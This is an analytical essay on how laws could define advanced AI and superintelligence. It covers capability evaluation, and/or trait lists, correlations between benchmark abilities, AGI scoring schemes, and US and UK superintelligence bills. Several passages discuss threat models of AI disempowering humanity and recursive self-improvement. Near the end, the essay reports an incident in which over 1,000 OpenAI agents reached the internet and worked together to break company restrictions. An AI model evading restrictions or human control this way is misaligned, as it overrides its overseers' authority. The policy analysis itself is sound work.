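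A developer can instead try the modification. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). These versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. The result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

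This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model. But it shows only what one team achieved with the methods of the time, and someone may later do better. Producing it also requires skilled staff and spare computing power, which OpenAI has and a university laboratory may not.

### Testing the whole system

If tools and scaffolding supply a trait the model lacks, evaluators can test the model with them attached. Burden and colleagues recommend doing this even when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. They would fix the set of tools in advance and use the same set for every model.

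According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must match their tests of the most advanced models to the abilities of likely misusers and to the models' expected use. For example, they might adapt the scaffolding and tools or fine-tune the models.

One model can be part of countless systems, which makes testing difficult. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed rules on banking conduct with five kinds of scaffolding. At 156 cases per combination, this took 3,120 cases for a single set of rules. One model was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The models were close enough that chance may explain some of the changes in rank, but a regulator who tested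 only one setup could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A fixed set of tools makes models easier to compare but may leave out the tools that matter most. Testing many setups will miss less but cost more. It may also be unfair to the company that trained a model to judge the model with tools that others attach, since the company may not control them.

### Counting traits and weighing them

Another remedy is to require any *k* of *n* traits, such as two out of three. This is a compact way to write a long list of sufficient sets. "Any two of knowledge, autonomy and a willing human" means:

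(knowledge AND autonomy) OR (knowledge AND a willing human) OR (autonomy AND a willing human)

The first two sets appear in the earlier example. The third is a mistake because an autonomous system and a malicious user cannot do the harm without the necessary knowledge. Counting the traits wrongly treats them as interchangeable in this case.

A weighted score can fix this by giving knowledge two points and every other trait one, with a pass mark of three. The table compares the rules, assuming for simplicity that the regulator knows whether a willing human is available.

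| Elements present | Harm possible? | Knowledge AND autonomy | Any two of three | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, autonomy | Yes | Covered | Covered | 3: covered |
| Knowledge, willing human | Yes | Missed | Covered | 3: covered |
| Autonomy, willing human | No | Not covered | Wrongly covered | 2: not covered |
| Knowledge only | No | Not covered | Not covered | 2: not covered |

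The problem with counting gets worse as the list grows. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists nine dangerous capabilities. A rule that required any three would accept 84 different combinations as equally serious, although nobody has studied most of them.

Weighted scores have a limit of their own. Suppose that biological knowledge and laboratory skill are together enough for one harm, while hacking skill and long-term autonomy are together enough for another. Suppose also that neither biological knowledge with hacking skill nor laboratory skill with long-term autonomy is enough for either. Call the weights *b*, *l*, *h* and *a*, and the pass mark *t*. The rule then has to satisfy:

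- *b* + *l* ≥ *t* and *h* + *a* ≥ *t*, so that it covers both dangerous pairs;
- *b* + *h* < *t* and *l* + *a* < *t*, so that it leaves out the two harmless ones.

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the four weights total at least 2*t*, but adding the other two shows that they total less than 2*t*, so no choice of weights works. The regulator would need to score each harm separately or list the sufficient sets, joined by "or".

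Weights also obscure judgements about danger. A company can understand why a law mentions hacking, but will find it harder to see why hacking is worth 1.5 points and persuasion only 0.8. I expect the written-out sets to be easier to defend in court, as long as there are only a few.

### Drawing a line through a gradual ability

Most of these remedies still need a threshold for having a trait, and most traits come in degrees. An agent that can work alone for eight hours is hardly more autonomous than one that can work for a minute less, and the same is true of each minute below that. Someone who accepts every step will end up saying that a simple chatbot is as autonomous as the most advanced agent. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

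The paradox shows that the exact position of a line is arbitrary, but not that the two ends of the range are alike or that a law should do without a line. People's judgement doesn't suddenly improve on their eighteenth birthday, but a fixed voting age is cheaper and fairer than having officials assess each teenager's maturity. Similarly, three horsepower has no special significance as the limit for a "small" electric motor, but manufacturers need to know which motors have to meet the standard.

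Pacchiardi and colleagues found the same problem when they asked how much someone must change a model before it becomes a new one. They compare it to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. They see no objective answer, but the AI Act's duties require a threshold, so they leave it to policymakers to set one.

What can justify a line is the cost of being wrong on either side. Suppose that missing a dangerous system is *r* times as bad as wrongly covering a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that a system is dangerous, covering it is the better choice when:

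*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

If missing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as covering a safe one, the regulator should cover any system with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. It should therefore set the threshold at the level of ability where the chance reaches 10%. The evidence may only narrow that level to between 4 and 16 hours of autonomous work. The regulator could then defend a threshold of eight hours, but not one of ten minutes or a year.

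The line also matters less if little changes when a system crosses it. A law could require a report at four hours, an audit at eight and official approval at 16, so that a small difference in ability never takes a system from no duties to the strictest ones. But companies and officials would then have more lines to argue about.

### How errors add up

Even with clear lines, tests make mistakes, and the way a definition joins its traits determines how those mistakes accumulate. As in the earlier example of a regulator judging three traits, an "and" rule catches only about 73% of the systems it should cover if each test catches 90% and the tests err independently. Under "or", the problem is false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of the systems that lack its trait, the chance that at least one flags a system with none of the traits is:

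1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271

The rule wrongly covers about 27% of such systems. Both problems grow with the length of the list:

| Number of traits | Systems with every trait that "and" catches | Systems with no trait that "or" wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 9 | 39% | 61% |

An "and" rule with nine traits misses most of the systems it is supposed to cover, even though every test is fairly good. A regulator could compensate by making each test more sensitive. To catch 90% of the systems that have all nine traits, each test would have to catch almost 99% of the systems that have the trait it tests for.

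Requiring two positive results out of three catches 97% of the systems that have all three traits and wrongly flags fewer than 3% of those that have none. It also flags 83% of the systems that have exactly two traits, compared with 8% when all three results must be positive. That is an improvement if two traits are enough to make a system dangerous, but if all three are necessary, the rule has mostly replaced missed systems with wrongly covered ones.

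These figures assume that the tests err independently, which they often will not. A fault like the token limit that hurt DeepSeek-R1 in Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial can lower a model's scores on several tests at once. The errors are then positively correlated, meaning that the tests tend to fail on the same systems. (Whether the abilities themselves rise together is a separate question.)

For two tests that each catch a fraction *s* of true cases, with a correlation of ρ between their results on those cases, the chance that both catch a system is:

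*s*² + ρ*s*(1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.9, this is 81% if the tests are independent, 85.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 90% if they always agree. With three tests, going from independence to perfect agreement raises the share that "and" catches from 73% to 90% and lowers the share that "or" wrongly flags from 27% to 10%. If the tests never err on the same system, "and" catches 70% and "or" wrongly flags 30%, which is slightly worse than under independence.

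Correlation therefore makes long lists less error-prone in these two respects, but it reduces the benefit of using several tests for the same trait. Suppose a regulator uses three tests for one trait, each of which misses one in ten systems that have it, and covers a system if any test detects the trait. If the tests' errors are independent, all three will miss only one such system in 1,000. If the tests share the same fault and always agree, the second and third add nothing, and the regulator still misses one in ten.

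## Whether AI capabilities arrive together

An "and" list misses dangerous systems that have some of the listed traits but not others. Such systems are rare if abilities rise together, and a regulator could then test one or two abilities and infer the rest. If abilities develop separately, long "and" lists will miss many dangerous systems, and average scores will hide serious weaknesses. Researchers have studied this mostly through benchmark scores, and they find that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, though individual models still have large gaps.

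### One factor behind most benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. Researchers use the same approach to look for something similar in AI. They apply factor analysis or principal component analysis to benchmark results, hoping to find a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in humans the first of these scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

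The share of variation that one factor accounts for is usually higher for language models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation on two leaderboards, the larger of which had 1,232 models. Krakauer reports that a later study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models and 12 tests, put the share at about 66%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component, which was close to an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Adding the second and third, which emphasised reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent using only weaker models. Hobbhahn and colleagues based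 their proposed EU ranking on this work.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that capabilities were less unified across 29 models and 27 tasks. They identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these explained 82% of the variation, but none explained more than 33%. The sample was small and the statistical fit somewhat poor.

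The models in these studies are now obsolete, but newer work finds much the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the index and a measure built from other benchmarks, across 118 model versions.

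*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu found that one factor explained 79% of the variation on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or work by agents. Zhu's main sample had 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

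A correlation of 0.73 makes "and" and "or" lists agree more often, but not always. Suppose a rule tests three abilities and half of all models pass each test. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of models covered is:

| Correlation between each pair of abilities | "And": passes all three | "Or": passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.73 | 32% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

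If the correlation between abilities is 0.73, 36% of models pass at least one test but not all three, so their legal status depends on whether the definition says "any" or "all". If the abilities were unrelated, the share would be 75%. When abilities are correlated, a threshold based on the average score works better than separate tests. In Zhu's sample, a model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its scores on the work-related ones, and using three factors instead raised this only to 81%.

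### Size, date and what customers want

The common factor may reflect model size rather than a general ability. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it mostly reflects size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. This cut the first factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no change. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A regulator deciding which of this year's models to cover should therefore expect abilities to be less closely linked than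 the headline figures suggest.

Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and split broad abilities such as reasoning into several distinct skills. According to Zhu, it found eight factors, and the number in any such study depends as much on the rule for when to stop counting as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to test collections that leave out relevant aspects of intelligence.

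Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the correlations, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

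If a law covers only systems that have every trait on a list, a company in a contingent world could escape it by no longer working on one of those traits. That would be hard in a deep world, because the trait would come with the others. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. Its analysis found a general component that captured about half the variation in its data, and a smaller second component that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agentic coding.

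### New training methods can separate abilities

Burnell and colleagues found an early example of one ability improving while another got worse. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). A list that required both abilities could have missed a model because the training that made it more useful also made it worse at predicting text.

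Krakauer looked for changes over time, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

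The last fall coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer concludes that AI is becoming more specialised beneath its general ability, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Correlations can also fall while abilities still rise together, because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most scores are close to 100%. The larger samples from 2026 include many reasoning models and still have one dominant factor, which counts against Krakauer's conclusion.

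Another of Krakauer's results is weak evidence that models specialise. Krakauer removed the general component from scores on five benchmarks and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weight in that component, so each model's remaining scores had to sum to roughly zero. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not models specialise.

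The evidence shows that a correlation measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next, though it does not show that general ability is splitting into separate abilities. A regulator who drops a test because its results always agreed with another's should therefore check from time to time that they still do.

### A perfect correlation with a missing ability

Even a stable correlation between two abilities shows only whether models that are better at one are also better at the other, not whether any model is good at both. If three models score 50, 70 and 90 on knowledge and 1, 3 and 5 on memory, the correlation is perfect, yet none of them can remember much. If all three scored zero on memory, no correlation could be calculated because the scores would not vary, and memory would drop out of the analysis.

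The correlations also describe only the models that were tested. A protein-design model such as ESM3 cannot answer questions about law or programming, so the analysis excludes it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. An average over many subjects will miss such a model, as will a definition that requires general ability in addition to other criteria.

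### Ten abilities, one of them at zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured how good models were at each ability, rather than how the abilities varied together. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as an educated adult's. They adapt Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence, into ten domains worth ten points each.

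| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model could store new long-term memories. One test is to ask the model for the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. Developers can partly compensate by letting a model read a very long text at once, and a search tool can compensate for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs will not be enough for tasks that build on weeks of experience. But a workaround may be enough for a dangerous task, which matters for a legal definition.

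A list that required at least half marks in every domain would exclude GPT-5, which reaches that level in five of the ten domains. The average, by contrast, can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

The weights within each domain can make a missing capability even less visible in the total score. Planning is worth one point out of 100, so a system that couldn't plan but was otherwise perfect would score 99%. Carlsmith's definition of a potentially power-seeking system requires planning, so it would exclude this system.

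*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with fixing its domains in advance, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a model's results. It also says the approach is unclear about whether a model has an ability that it shows only when prompted. The definition leaves out autonomous agency, so a score of 100% would not show whether a system had the combination of traits that makes people worry about loss of control.

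### Attempts to penalise a weak ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the total lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati instead calculates a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean to the much stricter harmonic mean, and then averages the results. With the same underlying scores, this method lowered GPT-5's result from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

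The objection is sound, but the new scores depend on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean, which lies in the middle of the range, should be zero for any model that scores zero in one domain. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. That result matches replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. Using one thousandth instead would have given about 31%. The final figure of 24% depends on the same choice.

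Fourati also considers using only the lowest score, which is equivalent to an "and" list. The drawback is that the result changes only when the weakest ability improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero under this rule, so a regulator relying on it would have seen no progress between them, even though GPT-5 is far better at mathematics and reasoning.

### Uneven ability in 2026

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were both out of date by then. Other work is more up to date. The ADeLe method, which Burden and colleagues used in their test of generality, produces 18 ability estimates for each model, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Unlike the results of a factor analysis, these estimates do not depend on which other models are in the study. They suit an "and" list well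 because a regulator can set a pass mark for each ability and see which one a model fails.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared several systems on eight abilities. Two Gemini 3 models did best overall, but the systems had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses. The strongest abilities included language, factual memory and social understanding. The weakest included planning actions, working out how to achieve a goal, and understanding that objects still exist when out of sight.

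The two bodies of evidence can both be right. If every new model improves on the last by a similar amount in each ability, the correlations between abilities will be high, and the same abilities will remain the weakest.

Some gaps between a model's abilities are very large. In spring 2026, leading models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. One common failure was to identify the effect of a single action correctly but misunderstand the environment as a whole. Newer models have overtaken both, so these scores don't show how well the best current systems perform.

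People also disagree about which gaps matter. On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the paper *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. The consultancy Forrester, in its blog post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accuses Marcus of abandoning the paper's definition for a harder list of ten requirements.

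An "and" list works especially badly when most models share the same weakness. If every model lacks the same required ability, the list covers none of them, however capable they become in other ways, whereas it would still cover some if their weaknesses differed. Once one developer solved the problem and others copied the solution, the list could cover nearly all of them within months. An average score would change much less. Full marks for storing long-term memories would raise GPT-5's average from 57% to 67%.

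## Superintelligence bans and lists of precursor traits

Lawmakers in Washington and London have started to define superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), one speaker said that its definition was still under debate, as was whether anyone could build it. Three recent bills define it in very different ways. One American bill requires three traits at once, another would ban any system that has even one trait from a list, and a British bill leaves intelligence out of the definition.

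### Three traits joined by "and"

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938 in the US Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, joins the traits of superintelligence with "and":

works autonomously for long periods AND matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains AND could potentially modify itself to circumvent human control

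A system that outperformed every human expert but worked only when someone asked it a question would not meet the first condition. The list resembles the combinations Carlsmith and Aguirre proposed, but adds self-modification.

The word "potentially" weakens that new element. Any system that matches humans in most domains can presumably program well, so it could potentially rewrite its own software or train a successor. Current agents already work for long stretches without help, so most cases today probably depend on the condition about human cognition.

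Whether a system meets that condition depends on how one divides the domains and which humans one compares it with. GPT-5 earned full marks in only two of the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it did not match an educated adult in most of them. Newer models would do better, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the best of them meet the condition.

S. 2938 would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and help Congress judge whether they could become superintelligent. The programme would also draw up options for government control, "including potential nationalization". Because the bill does not ban superintelligence, a mistake in how it defines the term might distort a report to Congress but would not make anyone criminally liable.

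The duty to take part in the programme depends on training compute, so a developer can work out before training whether it applies. A company that released a covered system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

MIRI is a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill but points out that it does not require companies to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally, even though a superintelligent system could be dangerous before release.

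This criticism is slightly overstated. The bill defines a developer to include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and every covered developer must give the Secretary of Energy information on request. The Secretary could therefore ask about an unreleased system. But the bill does not plainly require the developer to announce one, and the Secretary can't ask about a system without knowing it exists.

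S. 2938 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction on 29 September 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. The bill would make developing or deploying superintelligence illegal. They had published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September, and the definition of superintelligence changed before the bill appeared. The table compares the summary with the bill as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

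| Part of the definition | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| Range of abilities | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The first two changes make the definition narrower. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the summary came out. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's "match or exceed" wording covered a model already on sale.

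The sponsors may not have intended this. A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The 23 September wording fits the press release better and would give OpenAI a stronger defence.

The alternative test does not depend on general ability, so a system that was mediocre at most tasks would still meet it if it could plan and carry out a coup against humanity. This is sensible for a law about catastrophe, but nobody knows how to run such a test safely, for the reasons Cohen and his co-authors gave about long-term planning agents.

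### One precursor trait is enough

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes some of the others. The six include the capacity to:

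- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans; and
- modify its own functions.

One trait is enough to trigger the ban, which applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys the system, even if a company uses it only internally. The whole prohibition is:

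exceeds humans in most domains OR can destroy or disempower humanity OR has at least one precursor trait

Almost any system that met either of the first two tests would also have a precursor trait. It is hard to imagine, for example, an AI system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks but cannot speed up AI research. The precursor list therefore almost entirely determines what the bill bans. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" brought the headline definition closer to the sponsors' public statements but made very little difference to which systems the bill bans.

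The list has an advantage over a definition based on general ability because it covers narrow systems. A protein-design model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be illegal even if it could not write text, whereas S. 2938's definition of superintelligence would not cover it. The list could still miss some dangerous uses of AI. A system that helps a government spy on its citizens, for example, might have none of the five traits above.

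It could also cover harmless systems. A poker program that bluffs has the capacity to deceive humans, and a film recommender that retrains itself every night arguably modifies its own functions. Whether the bill bans them depends on how a court would read the words "could lead to":

- As a further condition, the phrase would spare the poker program, because bluffing at cards does not lead to superintelligence.
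- As an introduction to a fixed list, it would have no effect of its own, and the program would be illegal.
- As a general test with six examples, it would spare the program but reach traits that are not on the list. A better long-term memory could lead to superintelligence too.

The phrase "such as by" created a similar problem in Executive Order 14110, but the worst consequence of reading that order broadly was more reporting. Violators of the Sanders-Casar bill could face up to 20 years in prison.

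### Would the bill ban AI that people already use?

Schlangen argues that it would, citing the sponsors' own statements. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. The bill's wording for the research trait is "automate or greatly accelerate", with no minimum for how much a system has to automate. A company might dispute whether its models "greatly" accelerate research, even after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but the models could still qualify by automating some of the research.

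Based on the wording that Schlangen quotes, the objection seems right. A narrower reading of "automate", as doing the whole job of AI research without people, would exclude many current systems, but not those that can hack.

It also exposes a conflict within the bill. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies could then build or sell advanced AI if the department gave them a charter. But a system advanced enough to need a charter will very likely have at least one precursor trait, and the bill permanently bans systems with any of those traits, so the department would have few systems to approve.

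The sponsors' answer may be that developers can remove the traits. According to their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This could work for a trait that depends on specialised knowledge, but it will be much harder for hacking, which relies on the same skills as finding and fixing software faults. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs. The compute threshold fits that promise because it exempts smaller systems, but the precursor list applies to systems of any size.

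Before training, a developer can only predict which traits a model will have. A developer whose current model hacks well can be almost certain that a larger successor will too, but one trying a new training method may have no idea what to expect. Because development is an offence, a company might break the law before a test reveals the forbidden trait.

Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. That standard gives some protection to a company surprised by what its own model can do, but very little to the leading developers, who publish evidence of their models' capabilities.

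### Why supporters would act early

The sponsors want Congress to act now, so they say that current models have some of these traits. They support a ban partly because it would cover existing systems.

The main argument for restricting precursors is that a law that applies only to superintelligence itself may come too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that humanity would probably survive even the unprecedented catastrophes that misuse of AI could cause. But nobody could correct the mistake of building an AI system capable of permanently disempowering people. If a law applied only once such a system existed, people could enforce it only if the system let them.

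The time between a precursor and superintelligence might also be short. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the use of AI to speed up AI research "especially consequential". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do this research by itself, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Their improvements to software would not have to wait for new chip factories. If better AI researchers found improvements faster than the remaining ones became harder to find, progress could keep accelerating, and a legislature might have only months to respond after the first trait on its list appeared.

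Supporters also doubt that companies will stop voluntarily. Sanders's office cites past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. It also describes an incident, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A developer that can miss such an incident could also fail to notice that it has reached superintelligence, so a rule that relies on developers to report this would do little.

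Some people inside the industry agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Casar has also heard the objection, including from the technology industry, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement.

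Much of this disagreement is about *r* in the earlier formula, which is how many times worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to cover a harmless one. Someone who fears human extinction might set *r* at a million, and would then ban any system with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. A critic who thinks the danger is remote, and that a ban would destroy useful products, will choose a much smaller *r*.

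But a very large *r* would justify banning almost any AI whose safety was slightly in doubt, so it doesn't justify choosing these six traits over others. Supporters still need evidence that each trait makes a catastrophe substantially more likely. That case is fairly strong for automated AI research but weak for the mere capacity to deceive, which chatbots have had for years.

The formula also allows only two choices, banning a system or leaving it alone. An intermediate rule could require a developer to report a precursor trait, submit to inspection and get permission before going further. This would preserve most of the early warning and greatly reduce the harm from false alarms. The precursor list would work better as a trigger for these requirements than as a list of banned traits.

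### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In a podcast interview he called a "skinny bill" on RSI an important priority for the next Congress and said he thought it might attract Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to S. 5493. Schlangen notes that S. 5493 mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

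A law on this subject would need to settle at least four things:

- Which work counts as AI research. Forethought's examples of improvement include network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding. A broad definition would cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to tidy a training script.
- How much human involvement breaks the loop. If a person has to approve each new generation, approval could become a formality.
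- What counts as a new generation. A company might improve its agents every week through better tools without training another model.
- How much acceleration is too much, and compared with what.

The last point is difficult because the share of research that AI automates is different from the speed-up it causes. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the research almost instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest. Research then goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. A ban on "automating" research could therefore apply to a system that had only a modest effect on its speed. A ban based on speed would avoid this, but officials would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

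Congress could instead regulate the activity rather than the trait. For example, it might forbid companies to let AI systems design and train their successors without meaningful human control, while still allowing anyone to use the same systems for ordinary programming. This would address much of the complaint about banning existing products. It would be harder to enforce, because the forbidden activity would happen inside the company and might look like normal research from outside. But developers would at least know in advance whether they were planning to engage in that activity.

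S. 5493 has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and like S. 2938, it will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed by then.

### The British bill: power over human authorities

The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start work on an international agreement.

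ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, an earlier version of the text, starts with a broad definition of an AI system, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That would include an ordinary spam filter. The definition of superintelligence then narrows the field:

AI system AND can seriously damage the UK's security BECAUSE it can (neutralise OR displace OR circumvent OR subvert OR render ineffective) the relevant human authorities

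Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes almost identical wording from the bill as introduced.

The definition is based on the feared outcome, in which the people who are supposed to be in charge lose control. It does not mention general ability, autonomy or human-level performance. A developer could not escape it by making the system narrow, and nobody has to decide how many cognitive domains exist.

The word "because" in the bill's definition adds another condition, that the damage must result from the system's ability to defeat the authorities. A protein model that helped a terrorist make a weapon could seriously damage national security, but not through any such ability. The definition would not cover the model, though the bill's provisions on precursors might.

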